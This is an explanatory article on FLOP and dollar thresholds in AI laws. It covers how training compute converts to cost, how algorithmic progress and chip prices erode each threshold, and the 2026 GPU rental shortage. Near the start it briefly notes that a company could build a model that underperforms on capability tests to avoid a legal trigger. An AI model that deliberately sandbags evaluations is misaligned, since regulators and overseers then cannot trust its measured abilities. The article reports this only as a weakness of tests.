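# Dollar thresholds and FLOP thresholds for AI training, and how fast each erodes

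## Two units for drawing the line: operations and dollars

Some AI laws place heavier duties, such as safety testing and incident reporting, only on developers of the most powerful models. Lawmakers have used two kinds of threshold to identify those models. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications, used to train it. A FLOP threshold is a fixed amount of training compute, and a dollar threshold is a fixed cost for that compute. The European Union's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order used operations alone, while California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024, added a test of $100 million in training cost.

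Both kinds of threshold stay fixed as the technology improves. Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, which weakens both. Chipmakers keep selling more operations per dollar, which weakens only the dollar threshold, because developers can run more operations without crossing it.

### Why lawmakers use a proxy

Lawmakers worry about large-scale harm, such as a model that helps an amateur break into computer systems or make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that directly. Testing a finished model comes closest, but *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists many problems with using tests as a legal trigger. A model has to exist before anyone can test it. Small changes in the wording of a question can shift the score, and a poor score does not prove that the model lacks the ability. A company can also choose its tests or build a model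 that underperforms on them.

Training compute is a cruder measure, but it is much easier to use. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Developers who cut compute to stay under the threshold will also get a weaker model if they use the same training method, which makes this way of avoiding the rule less useful.

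More compute lowers a model's loss (its error in predicting data) so regularly that researchers speak of scaling laws. Lower loss tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can pose more risk. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect, and they want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter, with closer testing to determine what a developer must then do. They point to similar filters elsewhere, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires a platform with 45 million monthly users to assess its risks regardless of what it publishes.

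The first links have since weakened. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service: models do extra computation while they answer, other models generate training data, and updates are so frequent that it is hard to tell a new model from a revised one. They still rate training compute as the best measure available before release.

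A dollar threshold is a less direct measure of potential harm than a FLOP threshold, because money predicts a model's ability only because it buys compute. But it does reflect how much money a developer has, and so its capacity to carry legal duties. A FLOP threshold also reflects this to some extent, since at any given moment 10^26 operations cost about ten times as much as 10^25. When the European Commission decides whether to designate a model individually, Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows it to judge training compute from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training.

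### The first FLOP lines

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, set a general threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations" and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Developers of models above the threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, report how they protected the models' weights (the numbers a model learns) and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. As of July 2024, according to Heim and Koessler, no developer had officially reported a model above the general threshold.

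Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, call the order the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. His own order of June 2026, *Executive Order 14409*, uses neither unit. The director of the National Security Agency decides what counts as a "covered frontier model" based on a classified test of cyber abilities, and developers take part voluntarily.

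The European line is lower and still in force. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's consolidated text as of July 27, 2026, keeps it at 10^25 floating-point operations. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of models with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but may argue that the model does not belong in the class. The two lines differed by a factor of ten because they had different aims. On Heim and Koessler's reading, every model that existed in 2024 was below 10^26, while some of the leading models were above 10^25 and others below it.

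Both lines refer to a total, which is easy to confuse with a speed. Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to how fast the car can go. An NVIDIA A100, an older AI chip with a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second, would perform about 1.9×10^20 operations if run at full speed for a week. At that rate, a single chip would need about ten thousand years to reach 10^26 operations.

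Developers estimate the number of operations because they have no meter to count them. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the Act describe two methods. The first multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran and the speed they achieved. The second uses the model's design. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) per token (a fragment of text that the model reads). In an example from the guidelines, which appears in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, this rule gives 7.5×10^22 operations for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens.

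Pistillo and colleagues found no agreed standard for what counts toward the total. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data, but the EU counts cumulatively and includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data.

### From operations to dollars

The hardware method, run backwards, turns operations into money. The unit in between is the GPU-hour, one hour's use of one graphics processing unit, the type of chip on which most AI training runs:

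cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600 seconds) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. Peak speed depends on the number format. BF16 uses 16 bits to store each number and FP8 uses 8. The same chip performs twice as many operations a second in FP8, but with less precision.

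Most of these estimates use NVIDIA's H100 chip. NVIDIA's product page lists the SXM version at 1,979 trillion operations a second in BF16 and 3,958 trillion in FP8. According to NVIDIA's datasheet (2024), these speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut that lets the chip skip numbers set to zero, and are half as high without it. Training generally cannot use this shortcut, so the right figures are about 989 trillion in BF16 and 1,979 trillion in FP8. A cost estimate based on the listed speeds will be half the true cost.

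With BF16, 40% utilisation and a round price of $2 an hour, the conversion goes as follows:

- 989×10^12 × 0.40 = 3.96×10^14 operations a second
- 3.96×10^14 × 3,600 = 1.42×10^18 operations per GPU-hour
- 10^26 ÷ 1.42×10^18 = about 70 million GPU-hours
- 70 million × $2 = about $140 million

A cluster of 100,000 H100s would finish such a run in about 29 days. The result moves a good deal with the assumptions, even with the price held at $2:

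| Format and utilisation | Operations per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 10^26 | Cost of 10^26 | Cost of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16, 30% | 1.07×10^18 | 94 million | $187 million | $19 million |
| BF16, 40% | 1.42×10^18 | 70 million | $140 million | $14 million |
| BF16, 50% | 1.78×10^18 | 56 million | $112 million | $11 million |
| FP8, 40% | 2.85×10^18 | 35 million | $70 million | $7 million |

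As a rough check, PPC Land reports another of the Commission's examples, a model that used 6.5×10^23 operations over 370,000 H100-hours, or 1.76×10^18 operations an hour. That would be 49% utilisation in BF16, a little higher than the 40% assumed above. At that utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost about $114 million.

Executive Order 14110 defined a floating-point operation as any mathematical operation on floating-point numbers, and Article 51 counts such operations, so both treat an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one. Switching from BF16 to FP8 therefore leaves a training run's FLOP count unchanged but halves its cost. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, $100 million buys 7.1×10^25 operations in BF16 and 1.4×10^26 in FP8, so the number format can determine whether a $100 million run crosses 10^26, even with the same chip at the same price.

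Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a well-known version of this calculation in March 2024. *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* assumed H100s running in FP8 at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, which Clark took to be a bulk price. That gave $6.9 million for 10^25 operations and $69 million for 10^26. He then multiplied by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster failures and "general screwups", which raised the estimates to $10.4 million and $104 million. For the older A100, in BF16 at 60% utilisation and 80 cents an hour, 10^26 operations came to $119 million before any such allowance. These estimates reflect the prices and practices of early 2024, and they are useful now mainly as a record of what training at the two thresholds would have cost when governments had just set them.

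Other estimates from that year differ. Heim and Koessler put the cost at $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, with an H100 at $1.80 an hour. At that price, $70 million buys about 39 million GPU-hours. Doing 10^26 operations in that time would take 72% utilisation in BF16 but only 36% in FP8, so they too probably assumed something like FP8. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official questions and answers, estimated the cost of a 10^25 run at "tens of millions of Euros", a figure it took from the research group Epoch AI. That is several times Heim and Koessler's estimate. Accounting probably explains much of the gap, since an estimate based on rented chip time leaves out many of a developer's other costs. The discrepancy is harmless for a FLOP threshold, because no duty depends on the dollar figure, but a legislature that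 sets a dollar threshold has to specify which costs count.

### How a line goes wrong

Erosion is the rise over time in the capability a developer can reach without crossing a fixed line. Suppose a model that can break into well-defended computer networks takes 2×10^26 operations to train, and two years later better training methods cut that to 8×10^25. A line at 10^26 operations has then eroded, because a developer can now train a model with that ability without crossing it.

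Under-coverage means that models with the capability the law was meant to cover fall below the line. If lawmakers in this example chose 10^26 to have network-breaking models tested before release, the developer of the later model would not have to test it. Erosion does not always cause under-coverage. If lawmakers had set the line at 10^25, well below the dangerous level, the same improvement would have reduced their margin but left the model covered.

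Over-coverage is the opposite mistake, in which developers or models that the law was not aimed at cross the threshold. At $2 per GPU-hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million, more than most universities can afford. If the price fell to 50 cents, the run would cost $3.5 million. A research consortium could then train a model for minority languages that was years behind the leading systems, and still be subject to the duties that the EU wrote for the largest AI companies.

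Falling chip prices push the two kinds of threshold towards opposite errors. Heim and Koessler point out that cheaper hardware doesn't change the capability found at a given FLOP count, but lets more developers afford to reach it, so a FLOP threshold covers too much. Under a dollar threshold, every developer can buy more operations without crossing the line, so more capable models go uncovered.

Whether a line stays meaningful depends on which of these mistakes the law is supposed to prevent. If the law is meant to examine every model that can do a certain kind of damage, missing one matters more than including some harmless ones. If it is meant to keep watch on a small leading group, the line fails when too many models are above it, even if no dangerous model is below it. Erben and colleagues recommend this second use, with the line set to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because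 a fixed level of ability becomes harder to track as algorithms improve. Article 51 is also closer to this use, since it requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". In 2024, Clark worried that the line would cover too many models. He thought that few companies had spent $100 million on a single training run but many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more companies than it expected.

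## Algorithmic progress: the erosion both lines share

In the invented case of the network-breaking model, better training methods cut the compute it needed by a factor of about 1.6 a year. The training efficiency of real language models seems to have improved faster. Published central estimates range from a factor of about 2.5 a year to about 60. Over two years, the lower rate would weaken a threshold by a factor of about six and the higher rate by a factor of about 3,600. Much of that gap exists because researchers have measured different things, not all of which matter to a legislator.

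### Effective compute

The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor *a*. If *a* is 3, a capability that takes 9×10^25 operations to reach today will take 3×10^25 in one year and 10^25 in two.

Effective compute is a model's training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. A run of 10^25 operations that uses methods ten times as efficient as those of 2024 has an effective compute of 10^26 in 2024 terms, because a developer using 2024 methods would need 10^26 operations to match it. *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the think tank CNAS, projected that by the late 2020s or early 2030s developers could train models with about 1,000 times the compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 and about a million times its effective compute. Better algorithms would account for the remaining factor of 1,000.

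Now fix a line at F operations. Suppose some capability took R operations in the base year. After t years it takes R ÷ a^t, and a developer can reach it without crossing the line once R ÷ a^t is no larger than F, which is the same as saying that R is no larger than F × a^t. So the most that anyone can reach from below the line is

effective compute at the line = F × a^t

Tenfold erosion means a^t = 10, and taking natural logarithms gives

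years to tenfold erosion = ln 10 ÷ ln a

With *a* at 3, that is 2.303 ÷ 1.099, or 2.1 years. By the same algebra, a particular capability falls below the line after ln(R ÷ F) ÷ ln *a* years.

A dollar line erodes by the same factor. A budget of D dollars buys D × h operations, where h is the number of operations per dollar. If chip prices stay constant, the budget buys the same number of operations every year, but better methods multiply what those operations can do by *a* each year. Effective compute at the dollar line after t years is then D × h × a^t. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million bought 7.1×10^25 operations in BF16. If *a* is 6, that many operations a year later can do what would have taken 4.3×10^26 at the start, and a run of 10^26 can do what would have taken 6×10^26.

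*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates yearly progress at the frontier by multiplying growth of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from larger spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and rounds the product of 11.25 down to about 10. A developer who stays just under a FLOP line gives up the growth in operations from hardware and spending and keeps only the factor of 3 from algorithms.

Heim and Koessler advise against writing a legal threshold in effective compute, which is one way a legislature could try to avoid the problem. Effective compute can't be calculated until someone chooses a performance measure, such as a model's loss or its score on a particular test, and researchers have not agreed on one. Like a capability test, it can be measured only once the model is finished, and an outsider may need company secrets to check the result. Heim and Koessler think it suits companies'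 internal safety policies better.

### Estimates from statistical models

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted an equation to many models at once and covered only pre-training. It found that the compute needed for a given performance fell about threefold a year, halving about every eight months. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review by a researcher who had worked on some of the estimates. The data end in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, so the figure is now best treated as historical. Policy documents still use numbers of that age. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, taken from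 a 2024 study.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tackled one of the obstacles to measuring progress over many years. Most tests last only a year or two before the best models score near the top, so they say little about progress after that. The researchers combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability number for each model. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

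capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can divide the compute by exp(Δb ÷ k) and get the same capability.

Separating k from b is hard because developers tend to adopt better methods and larger training runs at the same time. Ho and colleagues estimated k within families of models that share a training recipe and differ only in compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, and exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) is about 6.

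That sixfold rate is estimated from twelve models. The Llama 2 estimate is 4 times a year and the Llama 3.1 estimate is 20, with confidence intervals that together run from 1 to 50. A rate of 1 would mean no erosion. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to drop it. When they tracked the models with the best b at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got a faster central rate of 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

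Epoch AI also points out that one earlier statistical model assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could lower the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

### Estimates from the smallest model at each level

A more direct method is to choose a level of capability, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how fast that minimum falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did this for models released between 2023 and 2025. It used compute estimates from Epoch AI and scores from an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which averages ten benchmarks. For each level on the index, it drew a line through the models that successively set a new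 record for low compute.

The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year. The average was 57-fold, which the title rounds to 60, using weights the author chose by judgement. Individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year because some lines were fitted to only a few models. After considering other evidence, the author estimated 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

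For example, the full post compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, two models from the same Chinese developer. The newer model came out seven and a half months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. But it cost more to run because its answers were much longer, which offset some of the saving in training.

In the comments, a critic argued that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result because both had used a lot of compute for what they could do. When the author removed them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks. Even so, the critic's forecast for the year to September 2026 implied a fall of about 13 times, compared with 20 times for the author's. Both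 thought 3 was too low for this kind of progress.

### Why the estimates disagree

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found both slow and fast progress in the same data. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, excluding reasoning models, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge. Improvements shared across the field reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly a factor of 3 per year.

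They then looked for the smallest model that could reach a fairly low score, 15% after a correction for guessing. The compute needed fell 50-fold among the major developers and nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. A model had already passed that score in January 2023, a little over two years before the end of the sample, so those falls come to roughly 6-fold and 60-fold a year. Averaging over the field therefore gives about the same estimate as the 2024 paper, and searching for the most efficient model gives one similar to MIRI's.

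Developers vary widely around the average in how efficiently they use compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some get up to 61 times as much from their compute as a typical small developer. Even within one company, a model near the top of the range used compute about 41 times as efficiently as one near the bottom. At the frontier, however, compute explains 80–90% of performance. Leading developers have advanced mostly by using more training compute, while better methods have mattered most for smaller models catching up with the frontier.

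Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, widens the gap further. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, so the large model's contribution looks like a gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues excluded the distilled models they could identify. MIRI included distilled models, arguing that developers will keep using existing models to train new ones.

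Better data may matter even more than better algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew 10 times a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient. Epoch AI doubts that design changes could explain so large a gain, since the two models have similar architectures, and suggests that filtered and synthetic data explain much of it. The cause makes little difference to a threshold, because a developer who reaches a capability with better data still uses fewer operations.

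The size of the training run could also affect the rate. Epoch AI describes experiments from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If this pattern continues, *a* is larger for bigger runs, and a line at 10^26 erodes faster than one at 10^23. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, far below any legal threshold for general models.

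Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports on a literature review and small tests by University of Chicago researchers, who found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and confirm. Developers below a line would then depend partly on methods that larger companies had already tested above it, and a company that kept such a method secret would slow the erosion.

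Progress also varies by task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses thousands of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six tasks, limits fitted to earlier models still described later ones, with an error below 2%. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, a single threshold could stay meaningful for one and fail quickly for another.

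The two newest estimates of *a* fall on either side of the Rosetta Stone figure. Epoch AI estimates about 10 times a year including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author admits that this guess might change from one day to the next. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) pools four estimates and gets about 2.5 times a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli is mainly interested in how many automated researchers a fixed stock of chips could run, so he relies chiefly on the compute needed to use a model, which no training threshold counts.

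### How soon a FLOP line erodes

A regulator who wants to test every model with a certain dangerous ability has to know when someone could first train such a model with fewer than F operations. The relevant measure is catch-up, which MIRI studied: the smallest training run that reaches a fixed capability. Distilled models should count, since a model that can break into networks is just as dangerous if it learned from a larger one. A field-wide average rate of progress is too slow for this purpose, because a single efficient developer can bring the ability below the threshold.

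Tuning for benchmarks inflates MIRI's figure, and so does the shift of computation from training to use. The second problem matters less for misuse, because an attacker who needs a model for only a few tasks may not care that each answer takes more computation. A range of 6 to 20 times a year seems reasonable for planning. It covers the Rosetta Stone estimates, Epoch AI's best guess and both forecasts from the MIRI discussion, but the uncertainty around each of them is much wider than this range.

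The table applies the formula to a threshold of any size. Its last column tracks one capability that first appears in a model trained with 5×10^26 operations.

| Yearly factor *a* | Source | Time to tenfold erosion | Time until the capability falls below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, pre-training to 2023 | 25 months | 18 months |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months | 11 months |
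| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 12 months | 8 months |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 7 months | 5 months |

The EU's AI Act took effect in August 2024, about 26 months ago, with a threshold of 10^25 operations. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year since then, a developer just under the threshold can now train a model that would have taken about 1.1×10^26 operations in 2024, more than anyone had officially reported using at the time. If efficiency has grown 6 times a year, the equivalent is about 5×10^26 operations, and at 16 times a year it is about 4×10^27.

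One case in MIRI's data suggests that this has already happened, within months, to a capability near the frontier. No model with a compute estimate had reached 65 on the Artificial Analysis index before July 2025. That September, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 and was trained with an estimated 3.8×10^24 operations, less than half the EU's threshold. Some leading models had no compute estimate, so another may have reached that level earlier, and a general score does not show that a model is dangerous.

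### Whether the line must fall as fast

A regulator could keep a threshold at the same capability by dividing it by *a* every year. Heim and Koessler argue that this is the fastest it would need to fall, because the law is meant to catch a level of risk, and a given capability may become less risky as society learns to deal with it. AI may help defenders as well as attackers, and institutions may get better at handling accidents and misuse. On this view, a threshold could fall more slowly than algorithms improve, stay where it is or rise.

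The argument is easier to test with one more symbol. Let *d* be the yearly factor by which better defences raise the effective compute a model needs to pose the same risk. To keep risk constant, the threshold after t years should be

F × (d ÷ a)^t

If *a* is 6 and *d* is 2, the threshold has to fall threefold a year instead of sixfold. If *d* equals *a*, the threshold can stay the same. Heim and Koessler's limit therefore holds whenever *d* is at least 1, meaning that society's position doesn't get worse. But they accept that AI may help defenders less than attackers, and that malicious users may become more numerous or more capable, so *d* could be below 1. If *d* were one half, the threshold would have to fall twelvefold a year, faster than algorithms improve.

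The limit also depends on using the right *a*. Heim and Koessler prefer to count only pre-training compute, and they cite estimates that later changes such as fine-tuning can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. They suggest a safety margin of about tenfold for such gains. A regulator who took the old pre-training rate of 3 as the maximum would lower the threshold too slowly if the real catch-up rate were 16, even if society's defences did not change.

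Defences also take time to prepare, and faster algorithmic progress leaves less time for them. In the table's example, the compute needed for the capability falls below 10^26 FLOP after 18 months if algorithms improve 3-fold a year, but after only 7 months if they improve 16-fold. Software companies can repair some weaknesses within weeks of learning about them, but preparing hospitals and vaccine makers for a new biological threat would take much longer. The argument for a slower cut is therefore more convincing for some computer attacks than for biological weapons, and no single value of *d* is likely to fit both.

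*The Closing Window* (2026) takes a stricter view. It cites a range of 3 to 60 times a year for algorithmic progress and concludes that governments must lower a threshold once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. That is hard to dispute for harms that society cannot absorb. But the paper also warns that lowering the threshold works only for so long, because such models might eventually need so little compute that a developer could train them on small unmonitored clusters or even a single consumer chip.

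Heim and Koessler argue that lowering a threshold to keep it at the same capability also brings in smaller developers, who have less money for compliance, and gives the regulator more models to check. These are reasons to hesitate before lowering a threshold, but they don't reduce the risk from the models left below it. Nobody has put nearly as much effort into measuring *d* as into measuring *a*. A government that leaves its threshold unchanged and still expects it to mark the same level of risk is assuming that defences improve as fast as algorithms do, by a factor of at least 3 a year and perhaps 16.

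## Hardware prices: the extra erosion of a dollar line

A dollar line usually erodes faster than a FLOP line, because the same money buys more operations each year. From 2023 to 2025, the average buyer of AI chips got about 49% more performance per dollar each year, well below the threefold or greater annual gains from algorithms. But in 2026 a chip shortage drove up rental prices, and by October $100 million bought less time on a common training chip than it had in mid-2024.

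### The second formula

With constant chip prices, effective compute at a line of D dollars is D × h × a^t, where h is the number of operations a dollar buys at the start. Now let operations per dollar grow by a factor of *p* each year. After t years the budget buys D × h × p^t operations, and better methods multiply what those operations can do by a^t. This gives

effective compute at the dollar line = D × h × (a × p)^t

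So a FLOP line erodes by a factor of *a* each year, and a dollar line by a factor of a × p. The time to tenfold erosion of a dollar line is

years to tenfold erosion = ln 10 ÷ (ln a + ln p)

Suppose *a* is 3 and *p* is 1.5. If $100 million buys 7.1×10^25 operations now, it buys about 1.1×10^26 a year later. With the newer methods, those operations achieve what would have taken 3.2×10^26 at the start, a gain of 4.5 times. A developer limited by a FLOP line would gain only the factor of 3.

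A chip's speed and price both affect *p*. If a new chip rents for 50% more than the old one but runs twice as fast, *p* is 2 ÷ 1.5, or 1.33. If rents rise and developers keep the same chips, *p* is below 1.

The formula for a FLOP line, F × a^t, has no *p* in it, so cheaper hardware doesn't change the capability at that line. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the developments that may require the Commission to amend its threshold, and Heim and Koessler suspect for this reason that the phrase reflects a misunderstanding. A regulator who lowered a FLOP line because chips had become cheaper would be correcting for erosion that had not happened.

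Cheaper chips could be a reason to raise a FLOP line, to keep it from catching more small developers. But Heim and Koessler warn that a regulator who does this accepts a higher risk, because the models the law no longer covers are as capable as before. The direction is clear for a dollar line. A legislature would have to divide it by *p* every year to keep it at the same number of operations, and by *a* × *p* to keep it at the same capability.

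### What chip buyers paid

The most useful series for *p* comes from Epoch AI. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch divided the total performance of the AI chips that companies bought by what they spent on them. The data cover 24 kinds of chip. An exponential trend fitted to the quarterly figures rises by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At the central rate, the performance a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years.

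Epoch AI measures a chip's performance in bit-operations per second, which is its peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 performs 989×10^12 operations per second in BF16, and multiplying by 16 bits gives 1.58×10^16 bit-operations per second. In FP8 it performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the result is the same. This allows comparison of chips that favour different formats.

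A legal count treats operations the same in every number format, so a switch from BF16 to FP8 doubles the operations that $100 million buys but leaves the chip's bit-operations per dollar unchanged. Epoch AI's series leaves out this one-time gain. If the whole industry made the switch over three years, it would raise *p* by a factor of 1.26 during that period, from 1.49 to about 1.9.

The 49% rate is adjusted for inflation. Epoch AI converts all spending into late-2025 dollars using the US consumer price index. Without this adjustment the rate is 45%, which is the figure to use for a statute whose threshold does not rise with inflation. When *a* is 3, using 45% instead of 49% changes the time to tenfold erosion by less than two weeks.

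Growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100. With *a* at 3, a dollar line would take 24 months to erode tenfold at the slower pace and 15 months at the faster one. From the first quarter to the last, performance per dollar rose from 5.6×10^11 to 1.4×10^12 bit-operations a second, or about 40% a year, which is somewhat lower than the fitted rate.

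A longer comparison gives almost the same answer as the trend. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was in 2016, which is an improvement of 49% a year. *Trends in Machine Learning Hardware* (2023), by Hobbhahn, Heim and Aydos, estimated that price-performance doubled about every 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning, or 39% a year. A *p* between 1.4 and 1.5 therefore seems about right for chip purchases over many years.

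The average combines buyers who get very different amounts of computation per dollar. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Much of that advantage comes from the prices used. Because Google designs the TPU itself, Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's profit. A startup that rents a TPU from Google also pays Google's margin, which the data don't include.

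### What renters paid

Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025 and covers only the purchase price of the chip, not the server. For most chips, it keeps the same price over time, so it could not show any later increase. Developers who rent chips pay prices that change with demand.

The research firm SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and neoclouds, which are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40% in five months, from its lowest point of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a series of contract prices whose midpoints match both figures. That series starts at about $3.05 in the first half of 2023 and had fallen to $2.35 by the second quarter of 2024. On this measure, the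 shortage returned rents to their level of nearly two years earlier.

The table converts these prices into the number of operations that $100 million buys, again in BF16 at 40% utilisation.

| Date | H100 price per hour | Operations for $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $3.05 | 4.7×10^25 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.35 | 6.1×10^25 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | 8.4×10^25 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | 6.1×10^25 |
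| Mid-October 2026 | $2.74 | 5.2×10^25 |

The October 2026 price comes from a different source, an index of neocloud transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others. The median advertised price that week was $3.53 an hour. At that price, $100 million would have bought only 4.0×10^25 operations.

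Advertised prices can also stay flat while the market changes. SemiAnalysis's composite index, which combines prices from cloud companies and marketplaces with its own surveys, fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. In March 2026 it was $2.80, although contract prices had risen by almost 40% by then. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips, which customers rent without a long commitment, tend to keep the posted price constant and let the chips sell out. On-demand H100s were sold out in March 2026, so a regulator who tracked *p* through posted prices would have seen almost no change even though many developers couldn't rent a chip.

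Several things caused the shortage. Use of coding agents and image and video generators grew quickly, and AI companies with new funding competed for the same chips. Memory prices rose several-fold, and server makers responded by raising their own prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or dropped new data centres, which cut supply further. By the time SemiAnalysis published its analysis, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September.

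Newer chips still gave renters more operations per dollar that spring. The composite price was $3.68 an hour for a B200, a Blackwell chip, in April, against $2.80 for an H100 in March. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 2.25×10^15 operations a second in BF16 without sparsity, 2.3 times the H100's speed, so a dollar spent renting a B200 bought about 1.7 times as many operations. But rents for newer chips then rose faster. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz of figures from the price tracker Ornn. Between January and October, rents rose by 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, an H100 with more memory.

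Higher rents slow the erosion of a dollar line, but they reverse it only if they rise faster than algorithms improve. If *a* is 3, algorithms improve by a factor of about 2.3 in nine months, and if *a* is 6, by about 3.8. Dividing those gains by the increase in rent gives the change in what a fixed budget could achieve:

| Nine months to October 2026 | Change in rent | Erosion if *a* = 3 | Erosion if *a* = 6 |
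|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP line | no effect | 2.3-fold | 3.8-fold |
| Dollar line, H100 | up 35% | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Dollar line, B200 | up 120% | 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Dollar line, H200 | up 160% | 0.9-fold | 1.5-fold |

For a developer renting by the month, then, *p* was below 1 for all three chips, and the dollar line eroded more slowly than the FLOP line. With *a* at 3, the dollar line did not move for the B200 and tightened slightly for the H200. Few of the largest developers paid the whole increase, though. SemiAnalysis reports that they often lock in chips for four or five years, and the rent on an existing contract does not change with the market.

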